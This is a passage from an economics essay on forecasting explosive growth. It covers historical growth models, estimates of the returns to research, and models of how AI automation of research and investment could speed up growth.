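When the data start in 1300 or earlier, both models put the median date of explosive growth before 2100. With later starting dates, the medians move by decades or centuries, and Davidson warns that Roodman's model fits the three shortest series poorly. The early end of the range is more stable. In the growth multiplier model, the chance of explosive growth reaches 10% between 2035 and 2043 for every starting date except 1800, when it reaches 10% in 2059.

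None of these tests removes the effects of more researchers, longer schooling and better institutions. A multiplier reflects everything that changed growth between two periods, so sampling it again for a future period assumes that comparable changes will happen again. The multipliers from before the demographic transition also include the effect of output on population. That effect later disappeared, and Davidson states that he did not adjust for this.

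Giving old data less weight helps with population but not with the research share. It puts more weight on the twentieth century, when extra output no longer produced extra people. But the official US research share also tripled during that time, so the most heavily weighted multipliers come from a period when this temporary source of growth was unusually strong.

The starting growth rate of 3.5% also includes whatever the rising research share and schooling are adding now. In the US accounts, temporary sources supplied about four-fifths of growth in income per person. That proportion may not apply to the world figure, which also includes population growth and poor countries catching up. But if half of today's growth disappeared, the formula would give a wait of 98 years instead of 46, with b unchanged at 0.55.

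For these reasons, the growth multiplier model works better as a summary of the historical record than as a forecast of what will cause growth. Davidson uses it that way, and describes how someone with a specific view about causes should adjust it. For example, if AI will not affect the growth rate for another three decades, he would move the median date from about 2082 to about 2110.

### Growth in steps

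All the dates so far rest on the assumption that growth tends to rise smoothly as the economy gets larger. Growth may instead stay nearly constant for long periods and occasionally jump. A curve fitted across such a jump would show a strong feedback even if there was none before or after it.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output since 2 million BCE in this way. Each mode is a way of producing things that grows at its own constant rate. A new one starts out tiny, grows much faster than the rest of the economy and eventually dominates it. His preferred version has three:

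| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects how Hanson combines the modes. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the two add up. The switch is more sudden when a is higher and very gradual when a is close to zero. He estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He finds this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

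By this estimate, the world economy is about halfway through the industrial transition. The growth rate would keep rising towards about 12% a year, which doubles the economy every 6.3 years, and then level off. That would be a large change, but well short of explosive growth unless another growth mode followed.

This model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve of the kind von Foerster used, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat biased in this model's favor because it has eight adjustable numbers for 54 observations (three growth rates, three starting levels and two values of a), far more than a simple curve has.

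To estimate when another mode might arrive, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes. A simpler version of his model, which adds up four modes, gives possible dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, plus 2162 if he counts the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. His preferred version gives 1976 and 1996, both of which have passed without a new mode taking over.

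His estimates of the next growth rate vary even more. In his preferred version, output would double every one to three weeks. In the simpler one, the doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years, and a four-year doubling is growth of only 19% a year. The method shows how large a future jump could be if it resembled past ones, but two or three past jumps are far too few to predict when the next will happen.

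Hanson cautiously suggests that the industrial mode of growth may be science itself, meaning specialists who spread knowledge through a network of others working on the same subject. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. If he is right, the rising research share was part of the transition to the industrial mode, and its contribution to faster growth would end once that transition was complete.

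Others explain the Industrial Revolution as a single change. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model, which Davidson summarises, the fixed supply of land at first holds growth back. Technology improves at a rate set outside the model, and eventually firms find it profitable to switch to production that depends less on land. Output then grows faster, but this change does not depend on feedback from population to ideas. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposes that the growth rate rose in one slow step from about 1500 to 1900, and he found little evidence of smooth acceleration before then.

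Some of Davidson's own results fit this view. When he fitted Roodman's model only to data before 1600, b was 0.18, and when he used only data after 1800, it was 0.03. Both are far below the 0.55 for the whole period, which suggests that much of the measured feedback comes from the difference between the two eras. Roodman's finding that nineteenth-century growth was unusually fast for his model also fits this view.

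The population estimates are too rough to show whether growth before 1600 was constant or accelerating. If the earlier series begins in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, b rises from 0.18 to 0.50, almost the figure for the whole period. The two explanations could also be combined, as in Jones's simulation, where population and ideas reinforce each other throughout and a jump in payment to inventors brings the take-off forward by three centuries.

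The step-change view provides no fitted curve for predicting a date, but it does not rule out explosive growth. Davidson argues that ruling it out would require a reason to think the steps have ended. Being unable to imagine another step is a weak reason, since people in 1600 could hardly have imagined industrial production. Economists have already described a possible next step, in which machines replace workers across most of the economy. On this view, the date depends on when that technology arrives and how much of the work it can do, and past growth rates are little help in predicting either.

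## How counting research effort changes the estimated returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology. If machines could do most jobs, r would help determine whether growth accelerated. Economists cannot observe r, so they infer it from past growth, and their estimate depends heavily on what they count as research effort.

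### One growth rate, two answers

When technology and research effort both grow steadily, technology grows r times as fast as effort. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

Jones puts US productivity growth since the 1950s at about 1.3% a year. If a modeller assumes that a constant share of people do research, research effort grows with population, at about 1% a year, and the estimated returns to research, r, are 1.3. If the modeller instead counts researchers, whose number grew by about 4% a year, r is 0.33.

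Both values reproduce the same past growth but lead to very different forecasts. If AI doubled research effort, technology would eventually be about 2.5 times as advanced with r = 1.3, and about 1.26 times as advanced with r = 0.33. The higher value results from attributing to population growth progress that actually came from a rising research share.

The division is exact only when growth is steady. If the growth rate of technology has been falling by x% a year and λ = 1, the denominator becomes the growth rate of effort plus x. For example, if technology growth halved over 70 years, x would be about 1 and r would be 1.3/5, or 0.26. When growth slows despite rising effort, ideas are getting harder to find faster than the simple division implies.

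### When output pays for research

To see what r means for an economy with advanced AI, write output as

Y = A · K^α

Here K stands for all accumulable inputs together. Today these are mainly machines and buildings, but they would include AI workers if AI could do people's jobs. The exponent α therefore covers more inputs than in earlier sections.

Suppose people spend one fixed share of output on K and another on research, and the price of each stays the same. If output grows steadily at a rate g, then K and research effort also come to grow at g. Technology grows at r·g and the accumulable inputs contribute α·g, so output grows at

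(r + α) · g

This equals g only if r + α = 1. If the sum is above 1, output grows faster than g, which speeds up investment and research, so growth is super-exponential. If the sum is below 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, sustains it.

With r = 0.33, α must exceed 0.67. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and, using an r of 0.32, get 0.68. They consider the condition easy to meet if AI can replace workers, because an economy that copied all its machines, buildings and AI workers should double its output. α is then 1, so any r above zero is enough. The size of r matters when output also depends on things that investment cannot easily expand, such as land or jobs that only people can do. With r = 0.33, growth can still accelerate if those inputs lower α by less than a third.

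With r = 1.3, the condition holds even if α is zero, so growth would be super-exponential without AI. But US income per person has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year since 1870. A modeller who leaves out the research share therefore overestimates how easily AI could cause explosive growth.

Steady 2% growth does not rule out r = 1.3, because the derivation assumes that the price of research stays the same. Research budgets today go largely to wages, which rise with output, so 10% more output does not buy 10% more research. The growth of research effort is stronger evidence against r = 1.3. If r were 1.3, effort growing by 4% a year would have raised technology by about 5% a year.

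The 0.67 threshold is also too low, because Jones measures technology by how much it raises the productivity of labour, while A in the equation above multiplies all output. If capital's exponent is 0.4, a 1% improvement in Jones's measure raises output by only 0.6% with capital fixed. His 1.3% then becomes about 0.8%, r falls to 0.2, and α must exceed 0.8.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured effort

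The best-known estimate of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides research spending by scientists' pay to get an "effective number of researchers". Clancy's review, which has the same title, gives an example. If an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million while a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 to $80,000, the effective number is 1,000 in both years. The industry employs fewer than 1,000 actual scientists because some of the budget pays for equipment and materials.

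They then divide technology's growth rate by this number to get research productivity. Research productivity for the whole US economy fell sharply after the 1930s, and the r of about 1/3 used in earlier sections comes from that fall.

The same calculation for individual technologies gives a wide range:

| Measure of technology | 1−φ | Implied r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a computer chip | 0.2 | 5 |
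| US productivity | 3 | 0.33 |
| Corn and soybean yields | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 |

The other case studies cover cotton and wheat yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of clinical trials or scientific articles, and results by the years of life saved. For firms, they measured results by sales, employment, sales per employee and stock-market value. Research productivity fell in almost every case, and the average value of 1−φ across the cases was also about 3.

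The r of 5 for chips means that 1% more research effort eventually puts 5% more transistors on a chip. This raises economic output by far less than 5%, so the figure does not imply that chip research could make the economy explode. The test of r + α is valid only with an r for the productivity of the whole economy. The same caution applies to the estimates for AI software in the next section.

Other researchers have found similar declines elsewhere. According to Clancy, firms in China and Germany also need more and more research to raise sales and similar measures by a given percentage. A study of a wider set of countries and industries from 1996 to 2015 also found a general decline, with some exceptions. Clancy concludes that economists largely agree about these patterns but disagree about what they mean.

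### Equal gains and new kinds of technology

Part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means. Clancy illustrates it with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from around 100 to around 150, so annual yield growth fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would see this as ideas getting harder to find, but their critics reply that the same effort kept producing the same gain in bushels per acre.

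In the idea production function, if equal effort produces equal gains, then φ = 0 and r equals λ. If this held for the whole economy and no research were duplicated, r would be 1, and growth would be super-exponential for any α above zero. The national figures do not support this. Their φ of about −2 means that even equal absolute gains in productivity have required more and more effort. The example also simplifies the case of corn, for which Bloom and colleagues find a much lower r.

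Other critics argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may have become harder, for example, but people invented cars. If so, studies of a single product would understate r. This objection applies less to the national estimate, which includes new kinds of product to the extent that productivity statistics capture their value. Bloom and colleagues' results for years of life saved and for firms' sales also allow for switches to new technologies, such as from antibiotics to gene therapy, and still show a decline in research productivity.

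### Laboratories as well as researchers

Bloom and colleagues' measure includes each year's spending on laboratories but not the equipment that researchers already have. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates the total US stock of research capital by adding up past research investment and assuming that 15% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Between 1968 and 2019, this stock grew by 3.4% a year, while labour in research-related occupations grew by 2.1%.

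They estimate an elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment of 0.7 to 0.8. If researchers' pay rose by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, laboratories would use only about 7 to 8% more equipment per researcher. Because the elasticity is below 1, neither input easily replaces the other, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. In their view, ideas may seem harder to find because researchers lack the increasingly sophisticated equipment they need.

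That conclusion depends on how Growiec and his co-authors measure ideas. When they use new patent applications, the overall productivity of research fluctuates around a constant level. When they use productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, the productivity of researchers falls by about 2.5% a year and that of research capital by about 3%. Growiec and his co-authors suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may prevent firms from using new inventions.

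Counting equipment lowers r, because equipment grew faster than the research workforce. If equipment has a weight of one third, as Growiec and colleagues assume in their main estimates, effort grew by about 2.5% a year instead of 2.1%, which makes r about a sixth lower. But the spending-based method already gives growth of 2.45% for the same period, so the estimate from Bloom and colleagues would hardly change. The capital series is only a rough guide to equipment, because official figures for research investment include researchers' pay.

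The value of 1/3 for r comes from a period when researchers and their equipment both increased. If AI supplied many more researchers but laboratories did not expand, a forecast using this r would overstate how much technology improves.

### More patents without faster growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence and separates the production of ideas from their effect on growth. It links US patents to census records of all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Research inputs tripled over the period, but growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

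Fort and colleagues find that the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. When they look only at companies listed on the stock market, they find a decline, as earlier work did. But patents cited by other firms and breakthrough patents both rose per dollar, even among listed companies. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s.

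Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth left over after accounting for firms' own patents declined, especially after 2002.

The 4.8% cannot be turned into an r of 0.48. It describes patents within a single firm, leaves out the benefit to other firms, and is a correlation that may not reflect cause and effect. For a forecast of output, r is the product of two responses:

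r = (% more ideas from 1% more effort) × (% more productivity from 1% more ideas)

In the data from Growiec and colleagues, the number of patents in force grew 2.4% a year, about as fast as the effective number of researchers. If patents measured technology directly, r would be around 1. But if 1% more patents raised productivity by only a third of 1%, r would still be 0.33. So evidence that firms find patentable ideas as easily as before is not enough by itself to justify a higher estimate of r.

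Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the possible influences on growth. If these slowed productivity growth for reasons unrelated to research, then research contributed more than the productivity figures show, and r is above 0.33. But they also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. In that case, the slower growth reflects a lower return to research for the economy as a whole, and the low estimate of r is correct. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

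### What productivity statistics add and leave out

Some research aims at results that barely show up in productivity statistics, such as longer lives or free online services. This affects the estimate of r only if the share of such research has changed. Suppose all research initially aimed at measured output, but only half did 70 years later. Effort aimed at measured output would then have grown by about 3% a year instead of 4%, and r would be 0.43.

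Computer chips are one example. Kressel, in an essay cited by Clancy, argues that much chip research now goes into improvements other than the number of transistors, such as energy efficiency. Counting all chip research as effort but only the number of transistors as output makes r for chips look too low. Medical research does not obviously fit this pattern, because its productivity fell even when Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved.

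Productivity can also rise without new technology. Growiec and colleagues cite a finding that about half of US productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from sales shifting to firms with high markups. If even a quarter of the growth since the 1950s came from causes other than new technology, r would be about 0.25. Changes that have little to do with research can also slow productivity growth. Clancy reports that some of the slowdown since 2000 came from people spending more on services and moving around the country less.

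Institutions and education can affect the estimate through δ. With λ = 1,

growth rate of technology = r × (growth rate of effort + growth rate of δ)

Clancy lists several changes that may have lowered δ, including companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and pressure to collect citations. If δ fell by 1% a year, r would be 0.43 instead of 0.33. If better training and communication raised δ by 1% a year, r would be 0.26.

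The table below compares several of these corrections, applied one at a time. The 0.3-point figure for other influences is only an illustration. The figure for ability comes from Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of how far the average researcher's ability has fallen.

| Correction | Technology growth | Effort growth | r | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Technology measured by its effect on output | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
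| Gains from less misallocation excluded | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Other influences slowed growth by 0.3 points | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Half of research now has unmeasured aims | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Average researcher ability fell | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Counting population instead of researchers gives an r of 1.3, a much larger change than any one of these corrections makes. The last three corrections together would raise r to about 0.9, but only if all three are right and none of the corrections that lower r apply.

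Erdil and Besiroglu also caution that if institutions are a deeper cause of growth than the number of people working on new ideas, forecasters should be less confident that a larger workforce alone would produce explosive growth. Estimates of r from the past century reflect what researchers achieved under the institutions of that time, which might not work as well with a sudden, very large increase in research.

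## Research effort in models where AI replaces labour

Estimates of the returns to research are based on a century in which people did the research. If AI systems could do it, research effort would depend on how much computing power the world builds and how much of that runs AI researchers, rather than on the size of the population and the share of people who become scientists.

### What takes the place of the research share

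Like the number of workers times the research share, AI research effort is a product:

AI research effort = computing power × fraction used for research × research work per unit of computing power

Investment determines how fast computing power grows:

new computing power per year = output × fraction invested in computing × computing power per dollar

A third fraction, the share of research tasks that AI can do, determines how far this effort can replace people.

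Neither the research share nor any of these AI fractions can exceed 100%. But the research share multiplies the number of workers, which stopped rising with output after the demographic transition, while the AI fractions multiply output and the efficiency of chips and software, all of which research can increase. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year and the economy grows by 3% a year, the amount of new computing power bought with a constant fraction of output rises by 34% a year. This is what Davidson's 2021 report means by AI making labour accumulable again.

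A rising fraction can still matter a great deal for a while. An AI company that went from using 10% of its computing power for research to using 50% would raise its research effort fivefold, but only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which gives the same fivefold increase in 16 months. However, part of that growth comes from companies spending a rising fraction of the world's output on chips, which can't continue for long. In the example above, growth would fall to 34% a year once the fraction stopped rising. A forecaster who extends the recent growth of computing power therefore implicitly assumes that this fraction will keep rising, much as Roodman's curve makes an implicit assumption about the research share.

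### Research tasks that still need people

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a large number of tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution σ describes how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The three economists concentrate on values below 1, for which every task is necessary. If machines are so plentiful that their own tasks never cause delays, research effort reaches a maximum of

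R = number of researchers / (1−β)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. When machines take over half of the tasks, twice as many researchers can work on each remaining task, and only half as many tasks slow the research. Research effort therefore rises up to fourfold.

| Share of research tasks automated | Maximum rise in research effort (σ = 0.5) | Eventual rise in technology (r = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
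| 50% | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 22-fold |

Automation's effect on research effort has no upper limit, because the share of tasks left for people can keep shrinking. The effect is also very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, the middle of the range that Growiec and his co-authors estimated for researchers and their equipment, automating half of the tasks could raise research effort 16-fold.

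When ideas get harder to find, a single jump in automation raises output but not its long-run growth rate. Continuing automation can sustain growth, even with a fixed number of researchers. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, effective research effort grows by 4% a year. That is about as fast as the number of US researchers has grown, so steady automation could keep growth at its usual pace, without making it explosive, once the research share stops rising.

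Aghion and colleagues mention data analysis and genome sequencing among the research tasks that machines have already taken over. If this automation had added 1% a year to effective research effort since the 1950s, on top of growth in the number of researchers, r would be 0.26 instead of 0.33.

Under full automation, capital replaces researchers in the idea production function, and the supply of capital grows with output. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises forever but remains finite at any date. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite in a finite time.

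Growth can explode before automation is complete if tasks substitute for one another more easily. At σ = 1, the condition is

α + β·r > 1

where α is the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do. With β = 1 this becomes the earlier condition that r + α exceed 1. Partial automation of research scales down the contribution of r.

| Share of goods tasks automated (α) | Share of research tasks needed, r = 0.33 | Share of research tasks needed, r = 0.20 |
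|---|---|---|
| 40% | impossible | impossible |
| 70% | over 90% | impossible |
| 80% | over 60% | impossible |
| 90% | over 30% | over 50% |
| 100% | any | any |

The result seems secure, although the published proof contained a mistake. Jones has marked the faulty step in his online copy and credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof. It is much more doubtful that σ is as high as 1. The estimates for today's researchers and equipment are below 1, and at those values even a few human tasks eventually hold back growth.

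Other limits could remain after full automation. An AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can, which would make research easier, but it would face the same shrinking supply of undiscovered ideas. Some physical processes may also be hard to improve, and when every input is necessary, growth depends most on the input that improves slowest. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and economic growth has not accelerated.

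### Fixed, scheduled and chosen investment

Modellers also have to decide how much output people will invest in AI, and this assumption can shift the predicted date of rapid growth by decades. Aghion and colleagues assume a constant investment rate throughout, and Davidson's 2021 report relies mainly on models in which people reinvest a constant fraction of output.

A simple example shows how much the choice of constant matters. Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, so that output is A·K. If people invest a fraction f of output, machines wear out at a rate d and technology improves at a rate g, then

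growth rate of output = g + f·A − d

Suppose that machines initially produce output worth half their value each year, with g at 1% and d at 5%. If people invest 25% of output, growth starts at 8.5% a year and takes 100 years to reach 30%. If they invest 50%, it starts at 21% and reaches 30% in 31 years. A model that fixes the investment share at today's level could therefore forecast 30% growth far too late, since people would have good reason to invest more when machines could do every job.

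*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as an early formal model of AI takeoff. In this model, the fractions of output spent on chips, hardware research and software research rise at rates Davidson sets in advance. They rise faster once AI becomes good enough to attract widespread attention, and stop rising when they reach a ceiling. Rapid growth therefore arrives earlier than it would if the fractions stayed at their initial values.

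The ceiling matters if spending reaches it before AI can do most research. For example, if spending starts at 0.5% of output and that fraction grows by 60% a year, it reaches a 5% ceiling in about five years. If AI has taken over research by then, progress can keep accelerating because better AI speeds up research. If AI takes ten years to do so, progress slows between the fifth year and the tenth.

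In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses how to divide world output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital. The planner wants the best possible path of consumption over time and knows in advance how computing power will translate into automation, so it is willing to give up a lot of consumption now to make automation arrive sooner.

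*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho attribute this to the large potential gain, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI do their work. Under the default settings, world growth reaches 23% in 2027, a prediction they consider extremely unlikely.

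Several features of the model slow investment down. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the cost of adding an amount i to a capital stock K is

i + a·i² / (2K)

where a measures how hard it is to expand quickly. If a is two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. Users can also switch on three further frictions. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of AI research, as private companies would if competitors captured most of the gains. Another makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers who lose their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks.

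| | Default settings | All three frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with 30% of tasks automated | over 20% a year | – |
| Growth with 40% of tasks automated | – | 12% a year |
| Growth passes 30% a year | at about 50–70% automation | around full automation |

Underestimating the benefits of research barely changes the planner's initial investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks lowers that investment from 24% of output to about 15%. In the settings that Potlogea and Ho tried, uncertainty about the technology therefore reduces investment more than weak incentives for research do.

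GATE holds ordinary technology constant. Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, and AI does not speed up research in other fields, such as medicine or energy. Explosive growth comes from the rapidly growing number of AI workers, so it does not depend on the economy-wide r. Including other research would make growth faster. But GATE also assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many jobs would need robots as well as software.

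When investment is chosen inside the model instead of set as a fixed fraction, the model can show people investing heavily before AI produces much. However, the planner is a poor guide to dates because it has far better information than real investors and can direct the whole world's output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the planner's investment and real investment as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

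### Several feedback loops at once

Research on chips can speed up research on software, and better software can speed up chip design. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several fields of research help one another and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that field by 0.5% and in the other by 0.3%. If both fields improve by 1%, the pace of progress in each rises by only 0.8%. The pace has to rise by 1% to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so growth slows.

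Now suppose that 1% better technology in either field also raises output, and that the resulting increase in research funding speeds up progress in both fields by 0.15%. When both fields improve by 1%, the extra money adds 0.3% to the pace in each. This brings the total to 1.1%, so growth accelerates, even though neither the technological loop nor the economic loop is strong enough alone. With more fields, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

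As with chips, a high r for AI software alone does not show that the economy will explode. The economy could still explode with a low r in each field if the fields support each other strongly.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to infinite output within six years. They also found that tasks still done by people do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough, which matches the effect of a shrinking human share in Aghion and colleagues' model.

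The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The speed of each loop also matters. Companies can start using an improved algorithm within weeks, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out a version of this model in which computing power and data accumulate in proportion to output, which amounts to holding the investment fractions fixed. If those fractions rose, the economic loop would be faster for a time.

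### Regulation, adoption and public funding

Institutions can affect each fraction in these models. Governments can restrict what AI may do, companies may be slow to use it, and public money can pay for research that private investors would not fund.

A rule that requires people to do certain tasks limits how high β can go. If people always had to do 10% of research tasks and σ were 0.5, research effort could never exceed 100 times what the same researchers could achieve unaided. This limit is very high but finite, so growth would eventually depend again on the number of human researchers. The rule would have a much stronger effect in the long run than in the first few years.

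*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between AI being able to do research as well as people at the same cost and companies using it for research. If slow adoption keeps people in research jobs for five more years, rapid growth could arrive five years later. The effective delay would be shorter if computing power and AI capabilities kept improving in the meantime, because companies would then have more and better AI researchers to deploy when they adopted the technology.

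Regulation can also slow growth before it takes effect. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may be spending less on AI now because they expect future legal barriers or special taxes on unusually high profits. Only a model in which investment responds to expectations can represent this effect directly. In other models, a modeller would have to manually lower the fraction of output invested.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review of explosive growth from AI considers nine counterarguments, including regulation. They judge most of them unlikely to be decisive, but list how strongly governments will respond among the main open questions. Potlogea and Ho are more confident that growth would survive the frictions they simulated. But they did not simulate a law that keeps people in particular jobs, so their results do little to answer the question about regulation.

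Markets could hold back research even without new laws. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where each invention takes two steps: machines can do the first, but people must do the second. As AI speeds up the first step, new inventions replace old ones sooner and inventors have less time to profit from each. In the extreme case, the private return to human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. AI may also make inventions easier to copy, which would encourage companies to keep them secret instead of patenting them.

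In Jones's historical model, this would lower π, the fraction of output that goes to inventors, at the same time as AI made invention cheaper. Public funding or prizes could make up for the reduction. They could also narrow the gap between the total benefit of AI research and the part that private companies receive, which is one of the frictions in GATE. Since that friction alone barely changed the planner's initial spending, subsidies might matter less for the first wave of investment than for later research that depends on people.

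### Spending and research automation in 2026

Actual investment is rising very quickly from a low level. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. Assuming world output of about $120 trillion and US output of about $31 trillion, the 2026 figure would be 0.6% of world output or 2.4% of US output. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, and much of the computing power will be used to serve customers rather than for research.

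The investment firm Vanguard compares the AI boom with four earlier investment cycles. AI investment rose by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in less than four years, generally faster than in the earlier cycles.

These figures are far below the 24% of world output that GATE's planner would invest. If the five firms' spending kept doubling every year while the world economy grew by 3%, it would reach 24% in about five and a half years and exceed total world output about two years later, so the doubling has to end within a few years. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. The spending therefore reflects profit expectations that may prove wrong.

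AI companies also report that their own models do a growing share of research work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work.

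Neither number measures β directly, because writing code is only one part of research, and leading work under supervision is not the same as doing it without people. Even if Claude fully automated 26% of research tasks, effort would rise at most 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. How fast the numbers change may be more informative than their level. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on self-improving AI, the management professor Ethan Mollick describes Anthropic's claims as a mix of sincere belief and some marketing.

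*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, offers a more direct test. Two of them explain in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that people have used the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. The paper instead defines a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing power. This requires that

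(returns to AI software research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Economists can estimate the first term in the same way as the economy-wide r, using algorithmic efficiency as the measure of technology. Estimates cited in the paper suggest that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and accounts for two-thirds of research spending, with staff accounting for the rest, total research effort roughly triples each year. The return would then be about 1 if algorithms needed a third as much computing power each year to do the same work. But estimates of the improvement range from 2.5-fold a year for initial training at the largest scale to 10-fold for the whole development process, which gives returns from 0.8 to 2.1.

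These values are higher than the economy-wide r of 0.33, but they describe only how efficiently companies can build AI. The second and third terms can still make the product less than 1. Cunningham and his colleagues combine all three and express the result using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises models' scores on many tests. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents became available.

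On this estimate, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be. In the same model, a loop of that strength would still eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as with no feedback, because each unit of improvement leads to a further 0.6 units, then 0.36, and so on. But progress would still depend on outside growth in staff and computing power.

The calculation also leaves out the economic loops, in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data. Those loops would need to supply the missing 40% for growth to sustain itself. The paper omits them partly because they work more slowly, but judging by the spending figures, they already seem to be active inside the AI industry.

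Cunningham and his colleagues stress that the 9% estimate is very uncertain, and they see signs that the figure has been rising. Self-reported gains are weak evidence because engineers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them and may spend the saved time on less valuable work. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun than against the prediction that one will begin soon.

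Even if the threshold were crossed, the acceleration could be temporary. Suppose two parts of training an AI model each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that part eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without becoming much better at most paid work. AI research would then accelerate without speeding up economic growth.

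Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AI agents to a problem produces more repeated and wasted work. This duplication corresponds to a low λ in the idea production function. Copies of one model may well duplicate each other's research more than people with different training do, in which case estimates of λ from human researchers would be too high for AI. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, instead points to shortages of data and computing power as the constraint.

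Better data from AI companies could settle some of this. According to estimates cited by Cunningham and his colleagues, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models it released. If experiments remain this demanding, millions of AI researchers could have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. One attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of experiments was inconclusive. Cunningham and his colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, the closest equivalent to the research share.
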